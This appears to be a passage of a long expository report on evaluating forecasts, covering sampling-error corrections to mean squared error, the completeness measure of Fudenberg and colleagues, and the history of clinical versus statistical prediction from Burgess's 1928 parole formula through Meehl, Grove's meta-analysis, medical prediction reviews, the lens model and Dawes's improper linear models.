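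Vivalt makes this correction for the questions where she could obtain a standard error. For the May papers, it lowers every MSE by 0.0091. GPT-6 Astra's MSE falls from 0.0236 to 0.0145, and the leave-one-paper-out average's falls from 0.0414 to 0.0323, so the model's MSE goes from 57 percent of the average's to 45 percent. In the abstract, Vivalt reports that the language model's MSE improves from 0.021 to 0.015, but the first figure covers all 862 questions and the second only the 538 with standard errors. On those 538 questions, sampling error accounts for almost 40 percent of the model's measured MSE.

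The correction works on average, but it can give a negative value for a single case, even though a squared distance can't be negative. On the 4-cent question in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, the effort formula missed by 16 points and the standard error was about 26, so the corrected loss is 256 − 676, or −420. The negative value only means that the formula came closer to the measured average than a perfect forecaster usually would.

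The sampling error also has to be unrelated to the forecast, and there are several ways for this to go wrong:

- A language model that had memorized the published results would have an MSE of zero and a corrected MSE of about −0.010 in the example above. A clearly negative average is therefore a warning sign of data leakage.
- Treatments that share a control group also share its sampling error, which makes up half of each effect's sampling variance when all groups are the same size. A baseline that predicts one treatment from the others in the same experiment will reproduce some of this noise. This is a good reason to leave out whole papers and not single results.
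- If researchers mostly publish large, statistically significant effects, the sampling error in published results is no longer zero on average, and subtracting its variance does not remove the bias. Vivalt suggests that this may be less of a problem in her sample, where nearly all the studies are randomized.

Finding which of two forecasters has the lower MSE does not require the standard errors. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) uses this fact to compare two ways of estimating the quality of a machine-learning conference submission from one randomly chosen review score. The result to be predicted is the average of the remaining scores. That average is a noisy measure of quality, but the noise raises both MSEs by the same expected amount.

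Noise still makes it harder to identify the better forecaster. For two forecasts f₁ and f₂ of the same effect, the noise ε adds −2(f₁ − f₂)ε to the difference in squared error. This term is zero on average but can be large in any one experiment, particularly when the forecasts are far apart. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, found that noise made it harder to compare forecasts of US economic growth, which has several imperfect measures. Forecasts made one quarter ahead should be better than those made a year ahead, and the evidence for this was stronger when the researchers used a more accurate measure of growth.

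### Why absolute error is different

Hoga and Dimitriadis prove that zero-mean noise generally leaves the expected difference in loss between two forecasters unchanged only if the loss rewards forecasting the mean, which absolute error does not.

Suppose the sampling error in every experiment is either +0.10 or −0.10, with equal probability. A forecaster who predicts the true effect exactly will always miss the measured effect by 0.10. A forecaster who is 0.08 too high will miss by 0.18 half the time and by 0.02 the other half, which also averages 0.10. Any true error of up to 0.10 leaves the average miss unchanged. Now suppose one forecaster is exactly right about one experiment and 0.14 off on another, while a second is 0.08 off on both.

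| | True MAE | Expected measured MAE | True MSE | Expected measured MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of 0 and 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.0098 | 0.0198 |
| Errors of 0.08 and 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.0064 | 0.0164 |

The first forecaster has the lower true MAE but the higher measured one. Noise raises both MSEs by 0.01, so their difference is unchanged. Noise can never lower the expected absolute error, but the amount it adds depends on the forecast, so there is no single number to subtract to correct for it. MAE may therefore favor the wrong forecaster in small experiments.

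### Completeness

Sampling error is one part of what Fudenberg and colleagues call irreducible error, the expected loss of the best possible forecast based on the available information. The other part comes from facts that affect the result but are missing from that information, such as a detail of the setting that the study plan leaves out. The measure of completeness that Liang describes is theirs, and they also set it out in the published version of their paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022). As a formula, it is

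completeness = (baseline error − forecaster's error) / (baseline error − irreducible error)

If the baseline for the two forecasters above has an MSE of 0.040 and the only irreducible error is sampling error of 0.010, their completeness is 0.67 and 0.33. Their out-of-sample R² is lower, at 0.50 and 0.25, because it compares them with an error of zero, which nobody could achieve.

A weak baseline makes every forecaster look better. If the baseline's MSE were 0.100, the two forecasters would have a completeness of 0.89 and 0.78. The second forecaster's share of the possible improvement would rise from a third to 0.78 with the same forecasts, and the gap between the two would look much smaller.

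Fudenberg and colleagues tested the measure on data from 179 students in Zurich, who stated the certain payment they considered as good as each of 50 gambles. The baseline forecast, each gamble's average payout, had an MSE of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, had an MSE of 67.38. This is an R² of only 0.35, but students valued the same gamble differently, so any single forecast per gamble will often be wrong. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the lowest achievable MSE at 65.58, which makes the theory 95 percent complete.

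They also asked people to make up sequences of eight coin flips and predicted the last flip from the first seven. Always saying 50 percent gives an MSE of 0.25, and the best existing theory achieved 0.2492. The lowest achievable error was about 0.2441, so the theory was 14 percent complete, having achieved 0.0008 of a possible reduction of about 0.0059. A better theory of how people imitate chance could achieve a much larger reduction, though most of the error would remain.

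### Estimating the lowest achievable error

When the same case has many measured results, researchers can use a lookup table, which predicts the average result for each case. Fudenberg and colleagues averaged the answers to each gamble in nine-tenths of the data, used those averages to predict the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every answer had been in the test set once. With enough answers per gamble, no other forecast based only on the gamble can do much better.

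With too few answers, the averages in the table are noisy, and the estimate of the lowest achievable error is too high. On a tenth of the coin-flip data, the lookup table had an error of 0.2592, worse than always predicting 50 percent. Fudenberg and colleagues consider the full data set large enough and estimate the remaining sampling error at below 0.0001. However, estimating 128 averages, one for each sequence of seven flips, from about 20,000 sequences should add roughly 0.0016 to the squared error. This figure closely fits their results on smaller samples. The lowest achievable error is then nearer 0.2425, and the theory is about 11 percent complete instead of 14.

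When cases do not repeat, researchers can train a flexible machine-learning algorithm and treat its error as the lowest achievable. Liang notes that the algorithm might do better with more data, in which case existing theories look more complete than they are. Fudenberg and colleagues test this with data on how people play simple games. A theory of strategic reasoning predicted the wrong move 49 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for random guessing and 41 percent for the lookup table, so it was 68 percent complete. A flexible algorithm based on decision trees was wrong 45 percent of the time. Using that error rate as the reference would have raised the theory's completeness to about 81 percent.

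The noise estimate can also be too low. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked language models to predict the scores of machine-learning experiments, and re-ran 24 of the experiments nine times each to estimate the noise in the scores. An AI agent had written the code for each experiment from a description, and might have written it differently on another attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn did not repeat that step, so they treat their estimate as a lower bound. Measuring forecasters against it will understate their completeness.

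A theory with high completeness may still be unable to forecast a new experiment. In the gamble data, the answers used for fitting and for testing concerned the same 50 gambles. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, used the gambles over gains from the same data, but drew the theories' parameters from the range that earlier studies make plausible instead of fitting them. This is closer to forecasting a new result. Prospect theory kept 66 percent of the completeness it had when fitted. Expected utility, a simpler theory, kept 85 percent, and disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of what they expected, kept 3 percent.

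## Clinical judgment against formulas, 1928 to the present

Psychologists' comparisons of professionals with formulas go back to a 1928 report for the Illinois parole board by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He examined the files of 3,000 men, 1,000 from each of three institutions, to see what distinguished those who violated parole. He used 21 factors, including offense, age and work record. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, knew of no earlier test of a formula against professional judgment.

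Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, explains how the scoring worked. For each factor, Burgess sorted the men into subgroups and calculated the share of each subgroup that had violated parole. A man earned a point if his subgroup's rate was below the average for his institution, which was 28.4 percent at Joliet prison. Men with a record of irregular work had a rate of 24.3 percent and earned a point, while men who had done only casual work had a rate of 30.3 percent and did not. All 21 factors counted equally. At Joliet, violations became more common as the total fell:

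| Points | Men | Share who violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 12–13 | 197 | 12% |
| 10–11 | 198 | 28% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 44% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76% |

Burgess compared his method with the judgment of prison psychiatrists, who had sorted men into likely successes, likely violators and doubtful cases. The comparison requires a cutoff that turns the points into a yes-or-no forecast, and later accounts use different cutoffs. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reproduces the figures from Paul Meehl's book, in which the formula was correct for 76 percent of the successes it predicted and 69 percent of the violations. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives 86 and 51 percent. Both pairs can be calculated from the Joliet table. Recht's figures come from predicting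 success for everyone with at least 10 points, and Meehl's match a cutoff of 7.

| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Points, cutoff of 7 | 76% | 69% |
| Points, cutoff of 10 | 86% | 51% |

With a cutoff of 10, the points did at least as well as either psychiatrist at forecasting both successes and violations. With a cutoff of 7, they did worse on successes and much better on violations. But the psychiatrists made no forecast for the doubtful cases, and Burgess did not report how many there were. The psychiatrists may have skipped the men whose outcomes were hardest to predict, whereas the formula made a forecast for everyone.

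The formula had its own advantage, because Burgess decided which subgroups deserved a point by looking at the same men he then scored, so the test was not out-of-sample. Grove and Meehl consider this problem negligible because the sample was large and Burgess did not tune the weights. They also write that expert opinion determined which factors were favorable, which does not match Vold's description. The distortion was probably small, since there were 1,000 men and Burgess made only one yes-or-no decision for each subgroup. All the men had already been paroled, so the data do not cover those the board kept in prison.

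The formula looks less impressive when compared with a baseline. Of the 1,000 Joliet men, 715 kept to their parole, so predicting success for everyone would have been right 71.5 percent of the time. Predictions from the points were right 72.2 percent of the time with a cutoff of 10 and 75.7 percent with a cutoff of 7. The gain is larger if the forecast is a probability. Giving each man the violation rate of his row in Vold's original nine-row table produces a Brier loss of 0.158, more than a fifth lower than the 0.204 from giving everyone the average rate, though this result too comes from the men Burgess used to build the table.

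Burgess's formula also relied on human judgment for some of its factors. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) says these included a personality type from a psychiatric examination and a "social type" such as hobo, gangster or ne'er-do-well. Vold doubted that a second person could sort 1,000 cases the way Burgess had. Illinois nevertheless introduced the method in 1933, and according to Stevenson and Cox it was the only state to use a parole formula until the 1960s.

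### Meehl's rules

Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. According to Recht, Meehl compared the two methods under three conditions. The question must have few possible answers, such as whether a patient will recover. Both methods must use the same facts, which can include interviews and life histories as well as test scores. The forecasts are judged only by their average performance over many cases.

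The condition about facts separates two jobs that clinicians do. One is to observe the patient and record what they see, and the other is to combine the records into a forecast, which a formula can also do. Meehl asked only about the second job. Under the condition about averages, a clinician gets no extra credit for feeling unusually sure about a patient. Counting how often such forecasts come true shows whether the confidence is justified. Recht argues that the condition about averages nearly guarantees that a well-made formula will win, because it rewards whoever knows the past averages.

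Few of the studies available in 1954 met all the conditions. In one of the better ones, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared forecasts of first-term grades for 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude test score into an equation fitted to earlier students. Counselors, most of whom had doctorates, had the same two numbers, several other test scores, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with each student. The correlation with actual grades was 0.70 for the equation and 0.69 for the counselors among the 89 women, and 0.45 and 0.35 among the 73 men. Meehl's book reports no significant difference between the methods, but Grove and Meehl call the difference for men significant. The book's conclusion seems safer, since a gap of that size can easily arise by chance among 73 people.

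In a larger study of the same kind, fourteen counselors, all graduate students, forecast the first-year grades of 543 students after interviews of up to an hour. Their mean absolute error was significantly larger than that of a two-variable equation, and their forecasts tended to be too high. At Harvard in 1936, however, three members of the dean's office and an equation forecast the grades of 100 freshmen about equally well. All four sets of forecasts had correlations in the 0.60s, and the equation ranked second.

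The largest gap was in a psychiatric hospital. In 1941, Phyllis Wittman published a scale for predicting how well schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 ratings, some as subjective as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character, and its weights came from her reading of earlier studies. Grove and Meehl took the results from one of her graphs:

| Patient's actual outcome | Staff correct | Scale correct | Scale's lead (points) | Number of patients |
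|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 49% | 85% | 36 | 139 |
| Slight improvement | 34% | 46% | 12 | 31 |
| Moderate improvement | 36% | 75% | 39 | 51 |
| Great improvement | 41% | 86% | 45 | 66 |
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 38 | 56 |

The scale correctly predicted the outcome for about 81 percent of the 343 patients, and the staff did so for about 45 percent. The staff also judged how well each patient had done, which Grove and Meehl think probably inflated the staff's score. The scale used ratings of the kind psychiatrists made every day, so the staff's difficulty seems to have been in combining them.

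Meehl counted between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one defines relevance. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie, because another psychologist had shown that its test statistics were too large. In 1954, Meehl did not think the studies justified a general law, because nearly all of them were about predicting success in training, a return to crime or recovery from a major psychosis.

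Some of the formulas had an unfair advantage, because researchers had calculated the weights from the same people whose outcomes they then "predicted". Cross-validation, or testing a formula on new cases, removes this advantage. In one study in Meehl's book, skilled readers rated records of clients' first interviews, and a crude index built from the ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the clients' later progress. On 47 new cases the correlation fell to 0.52. The index still predicted far better than the readers' own overall forecasts, which had no validity, but a similar drop could have reversed a closer comparison. Meehl thought that imperfect weights in other studies partly made up for this advantage. Of the studies with several predictors, only seven used efficient methods to set the weights, while eight others used judgment or some other imperfect method.

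The choice of clinicians can favor either side. Meehl complained that researchers often said little about the clinicians' qualifications, and one study relied on the guesses of a Bavarian physician about whom nothing else was known. Defenders of clinical judgment sometimes argue that a formula should be compared with the best clinician. In the study with 14 counselors, three had smaller errors than the equation, but none by a significant margin. Among 14 people of similar skill, a few will come out ahead by luck. Picking the best one after seeing the results repeats the mistake of testing a formula on the cases used to fit it, so the chosen person should be scored on new cases. Only five of Meehl's studies scored clinicians separately, and he called for research following clinicians over time to see whether the good ones stayed good.

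### A count of 136 studies

The book led to many more comparisons. Grove and Meehl describe the first results of a meta-analysis of these studies. William Grove, David Zald and three colleagues published the full meta-analysis in 2000 as *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*.

The researchers looked for English-language studies published since the 1920s that predicted human behavior or health, including diagnoses. Each study had to report the accuracy of at least one human forecast and one mechanical one. They found 136 studies, on topics from military training to corporate bankruptcy. The human forecasters ranged from people with no relevant experience to medical specialists.

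They left out comparisons in which clinicians and formulas had made predictions about different people, or in which clinicians could decline to judge difficult cases, as Burgess's psychiatrists had. If a "maybe" clearly meant a middling probability, they kept it and coded it between yes and no. They also had to exclude studies that reported only that the methods "did not differ significantly", because results cannot be converted to a common scale without the accuracy of each method. This probably removed some ties.

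In each study, either the clinicians or the formula had to have all the information the other had. In most studies the clinicians had all the formula's data and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. Any bias from unequal information therefore favored the clinicians, so better data can't explain why a formula with less information won or drew. A clinician's win is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either better judgment or just more information.

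The 136 studies contained 617 comparisons, distributed very unevenly. A 1965 study of a personality test, for example, compared two kinds of judges with a very large number of formulas. To keep such studies from dominating the count, Grove and colleagues used the median difference within each study as its single result.

They also had to put different accuracy measures on one scale. For hit rates, they used the arcsine transformation, which replaces a proportion p with the angle whose sine is √p. Hit rates near 50 percent fluctuate more by chance than hit rates near 90 percent, and the transformation evens this out. A hit rate of 70 percent becomes 0.991 and one of 60 percent becomes 0.886, a difference of 0.105. They transformed correlations in a similar way. They then counted a difference of at least 0.1 as a clear win and anything smaller as a tie.

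| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 63 | 46% |
| About equal | 65 | 48% |
| Clinicians clearly better | 8 | 6% |

The 1996 article, which drew on the same 136 studies, gives 64, 64 and 8.

The threshold for counting a study as a win for either side is higher than some later accounts suggest, including Recht's, which puts it at about five percentage points. Grove and Meehl give the example of a clinician who is right 50 percent of the time and a formula that is right 60 percent of the time. The threshold is 9 or 10 points for most ordinary hit rates and falls to about five only when the better forecaster is right around 95 percent of the time. A study in which clinicians were right 60 percent of the time and the formula 68 percent therefore counts as a tie. Many of the 65 ties could involve differences that would matter to a hospital making thousands of decisions.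 Grove and Meehl also argue that a tie should count in the formula's favor, since formulas are usually cheaper.

A clear win may not be statistically significant. With 100 cases, the standard error of a transformed hit rate is 0.05, so two equally good methods could sometimes differ by 0.1 through chance alone. But chance would give clinicians and formulas about the same number of clear wins, and the formulas had almost eight times as many.

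The count also depends on which result represents each study. Across the alternatives that Grove and colleagues tried, formulas clearly won in 33 to 47 percent of studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent. Even in the figures most favorable to clinicians, formulas had twice as many clear wins. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate.

The eight studies in which clinicians did better had no obvious feature in common, though the researchers had hoped to identify fields where clinicians excel. Experience and years of training made little or no difference to how clinicians compared with formulas. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview, where their skill might be expected to matter most. Among formulas, weighted regressions did best, and simple sums of raw scores did somewhat worse.

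### Counseling, hiring and admissions

Stefanía Ægisdóttir and ten colleagues reviewed 56 years of research on mental health practitioners in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006). They found 67 studies and calculated 92 effect sizes. In the 48 effect sizes from the most rigorous studies, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate than clinicians. According to Recht, 52 percent of these 48 favored statistical methods (25), 38 percent were about equal (18) and 10 percent favored clinicians (5). The similarity to the earlier count is reassuring, but the two reviews aren't independent because they drew on the same research literature. The advantage of statistical methods varied with the type of prediction, the type of formula and the amount of information available to the clinician.

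In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Nathan Kuncel and colleagues compared formulas with expert judgment in hiring and university admissions. Forecasts of job performance had an average correlation of 0.44 with later performance when a formula combined the information about applicants, and 0.28 when experts combined it in their heads. The formulas accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in performance and the experts for about 8 percent. For academic grades, the correlations were 0.58 for formulas and 0.48 for experts. The experts did worse even when they knew the job and the organization well.

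Correlations don't measure errors of scale. If the experts were also too optimistic, as the counselors in the grades study were, these figures understate how far their individual forecasts were from the truth.

### Doctors and prediction models

Recent reviews of medical research are much less favorable to formulas. The largest, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024), covers 41 studies in which clinicians and a statistical model both predicted patients' outcomes.

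Most of the studies measured discrimination, the ability to tell patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who later has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Burgess's points have an AUC of about 0.79 on the Joliet men, but he used those same men to set the points.

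The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.62 to 0.81 for both. Twenty-nine studies provided 124 direct comparisons. Models were significantly better in 31 and clinicians in 35, and the other 58 showed no significant difference.

This tally is not directly comparable with the one by Grove and colleagues. It counts every comparison, an average of more than four per study, so a few studies with many clinicians or models could strongly affect the totals. It also sorts results by statistical significance instead of size, so a large difference in a small study can count as no difference. More seriously, the reviewers judged 39 of the 41 studies to be at high risk of bias, which makes it hard to put much trust in results favoring either side. Still, these figures don't suggest that prognostic models usually rank patients better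 than clinicians do.

AUC, like correlation, also misses errors of scale. A doctor who estimates every patient's risk at twice its true value has the same AUC as one who estimates the risks correctly, but would treat too many people if everyone above a fixed level of risk receives treatment. Calibration, the agreement between estimated risks and how often the outcome occurs, detects the error. Only four of the studies compared clinicians and models on calibration, but the models did better, and this is their clearest advantage in the review.

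Diagnosis raises a different difficulty, because diagnostic rules usually give a yes or no answer. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, collected 31 studies of 13 medical conditions in which researchers had checked both a rule and clinicians against an objective test. For each method, they looked at how many patients it cleared and how many of those patients had the condition.

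In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the clinicians missed a similar proportion of cases. In nine of those 36, the rule cleared more patients, which would spare some people unnecessary tests. In eight comparisons the rule missed more cases, and it made up for this by clearing more patients in only two of those eight. In the remaining two comparisons, the rule missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms, so no rule did better than the clinicians on both measures.

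Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences to where each side sets its threshold for calling someone ill. The Joliet data show how large this effect can be. With a cutoff of 10 points, the formula wrongly clears 83 men who go on to violate parole and raises 195 false alarms. With a cutoff of 7 on the same scores, it wrongly clears 209 men and raises 34 false alarms. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the lower cutoff is better, with 243 mistakes instead of 278. If wrongly clearing a violator is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, the higher cutoff is better. Comparing hit rates alone therefore cannot show whether two forecasters differ in their ability to rank people or only in how cautious they are.

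Clinicians in medical studies also tend to have information that the model doesn't use, such as how ill the patient looks. This makes the studies a poor test of Meehl's question, which was whether clinicians or formulas combine the same facts better. They are more useful to a hospital, which has to choose between a doctor using everything they know and a rule using a few inputs.

Newer reviews mostly assess models without comparing them with clinicians. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) notes that many earlier reviews of such models ignored calibration. *Prediction Models for Periprosthetic Joint Infection* (2026), a review of 34 studies on infections around artificial joints, reports similar gaps and says that researchers had tested few of the models on patients from elsewhere. It also warns against ranking models by AUCs from different studies, because AUCs depend on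 which patients each study included.

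## Why a formula is hard to beat on average

Formulas matched or beat professionals in most of the psychologists' comparisons, even when the formulas were crude and the professionals had more information. This is partly because of how researchers score forecasts and partly because of how people combine facts.

### Grouping cases by their records

Recht adapts a standard argument from decision theory to explain why average scoring favors statistical rules. Suppose forecasters must predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as a parole violation, and must give the same forecast to everyone with the same recorded facts. We can then sort people into groups with identical records. If a share q of a group has the outcome and the forecaster states p for all its members, the group's average loss is

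q × L(1, p) + (1 − q) × L(0, p)

where L(1, p) is the loss when the outcome occurs and L(0, p) is the loss when it doesn't. The overall average adds up these amounts, weighting each group by its size. The forecast for one group has no effect on another group's loss, so the best forecaster minimizes each group's loss separately. Once researchers have chosen the loss, the only other number in the expression is q. The best forecast for a group therefore depends only on how often its members have the outcome.

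Of the Joliet men with 10 or 11 points on Burgess's scale, 28 percent violated parole. If the points are the only recorded fact, forecasting 28 percent for each man gives the lowest Brier loss, 0.202. A psychiatrist who said 18 percent for half of these men and 38 percent for the other half, with no ability to tell them apart, would have a loss of 0.212. If the forecast has to be yes or no and both mistakes are equally bad, it is best to predict success for everyone, which is wrong 28 percent of the time. A psychiatrist who predicted a violation for 28 percent of the men, but picked them no better than chance, would be wrong 40 percent of the time.

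Recht's argument that statistical rules are more accurate than clinical intuition "almost by definition" applies to the best possible rule, which uses the true rates among the people whose outcomes are still unknown. A real formula has to estimate those rates from past cases, and whether its estimates are good enough is an empirical question.

One requirement is enough data. Estimating a group's rate from n past cases adds, on average, q(1 − q)/n to the Brier loss. With eight past cases and a true rate of 28 percent, that is 0.025. A psychiatrist whose general impression of the rate was off by 15 percentage points would add 0.0225, and so would beat the table. Groups also shrink quickly as the records become more detailed. Grove and Meehl point out that ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 groups. Burgess's 21 factors allow more than two million combinations, but he had 3,000 men. He got around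 this by adding up each man's points and treating men with the same total as alike. Recht's argument does not support this assumption about how the facts combine.

The formula's advantage also depends on the future resembling the past. Recht warns that statistical rules become less accurate as populations change, and that some medical risk scores go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Clinicians have a similar problem, since their experience also comes from past patients. Under the rules of the comparison, anyone with evidence that the rates are about to change must share it with the formula's users. In practice, a formula fitted last year may have no way to use this evidence, while a clinician can act on it the same day.

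Finally, someone has to be able to record the relevant facts, but these can include facts drawn from written notes. Grove and Meehl suggest, for example, counting how often the notes on a juvenile delinquent contain words for aggression. Recht adds that language models can now process health records, so the range of usable facts is growing.

The shortage of data is probably the most serious of these problems for forecasting experiments. Two experiments seldom have the same plan, so each group of identical records usually contains only one experiment. Training a model therefore requires assuming that different experiments are alike in some useful way.

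### The lens model

Recht's argument assumes that people with identical records get identical forecasts. A formula guarantees this, but a clinician who reads the same file twice may reach different conclusions. Researchers can use the lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, to measure how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy.

The method uses a set of cases for which a judge has made forecasts from recorded facts, or cues. Researchers fit two linear regressions to the same cues, one predicting the outcomes and the other predicting the judge's forecasts. The judge's accuracy then breaks down as follows:

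r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is the correlation between the judge's forecasts and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the first regression. It measures how well a linear formula can predict the outcome from these cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's forecasts and the predictions of the second regression. Researchers usually interpret it as the judge's consistency.
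- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It equals 1 when the judge weights the cues in the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the forecasts that the regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge makes good use of something the linear formulas miss, such as an unrecorded fact or an interaction between cues.

Suppose a counselor forecasts students' grades from their school rank and a test score. With the right weights, these two cues have a correlation of 0.6 with grades. The counselor uses the right weights, but her mood and attention add random error to each forecast, with a standard deviation three-quarters that of her rule's predictions. So G is 1, C is 0, and Rs is 1/√(1 + 0.75²), or 0.8. Her forecasts' correlation with grades is 1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, compared with 0.6 for her rule applied without error.

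The loss is larger in squared error. If grades have a variance of 1, predicting the average for everyone gives an MSE of 1, the counselor's rule gives 0.64, and the counselor herself gives 0.84. Inconsistency alone removes more than half of her advantage over predicting the average. Shrinking all her forecasts toward the average by the best possible factor would lower her MSE only to 0.77, because shrinkage reduces the signal in her forecasts along with the noise.

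### Models that beat the judges they copy

The second regression, which predicts the judge's forecasts, can replace the judge. It applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency, so its correlation with the outcomes is G·Re, or 0.6 for the counselor. Researchers call this method bootstrapping, though it is unrelated to the resampling procedure of the same name. Fitting the model does not require any outcomes, so the method is useful when outcomes arrive late or nobody records them.

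The model also leaves out any valid information in the judge's departures from the linear rule. To do as well as her own model, the counselor would need a C of 0.25.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with statistical models that copied their judgments. Each psychologist judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, using only their 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Seven hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed the patients. The typical psychologist's judgments had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they copied.

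Goldberg also fitted the models to a seventh of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest. The models did better in 79 percent of these comparisons, and in 72 percent when fitted to only a tenth of the patients.

The gain was reliable but small. The psychologists' average Rs was 0.77, so their inconsistency should have lowered their correlation with the actual diagnoses by about 0.07. But their C of 0.08 raised it by roughly 0.05, so not all of their departures from a linear rule were noise. Their weights were a larger problem. A regression fitted to the actual diagnoses had a correlation of 0.46 on the patients used to fit it, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist. Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments gave 0.35, better than the typical model, and modeling that average did not improve it.

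Karelaia and Hogarth (2007, *Determinants of linear judgment*) collected lens model results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, the judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcomes, while linear models of the judges had a correlation of 0.64 (G·Re). These models fit the judges' predictions with an average correlation of 0.80 (Rs), and their output had a correlation of 0.81 with that of linear models of the outcomes (G). The residuals of the two kinds of model had a correlation of 0.05 (C). The models' advantage was smaller when judges had more expertise. The 0.64 probably overstates the models' accuracy somewhat, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it from the cases used to fit the regressions. They note that only a test on new cases would resolve this.

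Many of those tasks were laboratory exercises in which participants received feedback. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies with feedback and focused on realistic decisions. The model outperformed the judges in 42 of 52 tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07, but it was 0.03 over experts and 0.12 over novices. The gain over experts is the more relevant figure for someone choosing between a professional and a model of that professional.

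### Equal and random weights

If a model of a judge works because it preserves the judge's expertise and removes the noise, it should beat a model whose weights contain no expertise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test of this idea. Dawes and Corrigan put the cues on a common scale and chose only the direction of each one, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favor. They drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each data set, and also tried equal weights. The table gives correlations with the outcomes, averaged over judges or random draws where there were several.

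| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

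The patients in the top row are Goldberg's. In the next two rows, 80 students at the University of Illinois and 41 at the University of Oregon used ten measures to predict the first-year grades of the same 90 Illinois psychology students. The fourth row compares an Oregon admissions committee's judgments with the ratings that professors later gave the students, but the committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students and could easily be far off. In the last study, participants learned to estimate numbers that the experimenters had assigned to ellipses using a formula that multiplied the ellipses' features. Adding the features instead still gave 0.97.

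Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better, in four of the five rows, and equal weights did better than the models in all five. The judges' weights therefore seem to have contributed little beyond the direction of each cue, and most of the models' advantage came from consistency.

Dawes explains that weights near the best ones predict almost as accurately. Suppose the best weights for two uncorrelated cues are 2 and 1, but a formula weights them equally. Its predictions correlate 0.95 with those of the best formula, so G is 0.95, and a best possible correlation of 0.6 with the outcome falls only to 0.57. If the cues are positively correlated, the loss is smaller still. The cues need to be on a common scale first, because otherwise a test score of 750 would swamp a grade average of 3.3. This may be one reason Grove and colleagues found that simple sums of raw scores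 did somewhat worse than weighted formulas.

Equal weights can even beat a regression, because they do not have to be estimated from limited data. According to Dawes, the two methods do equally well at about 15 to 20 cases per cue. The table fits this quite well. The regression clearly beat equal weights for the psychiatric patients, with 78 cases per cue, but did slightly worse for the Illinois grades, with nine.

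Experts still have to choose the cues and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. In one study Dawes cites, doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells a much simpler example, a formula that subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. The sign of the result correctly classified 40 of 42 couples as happy or unhappy, while calling every couple happy would have been right for 30.

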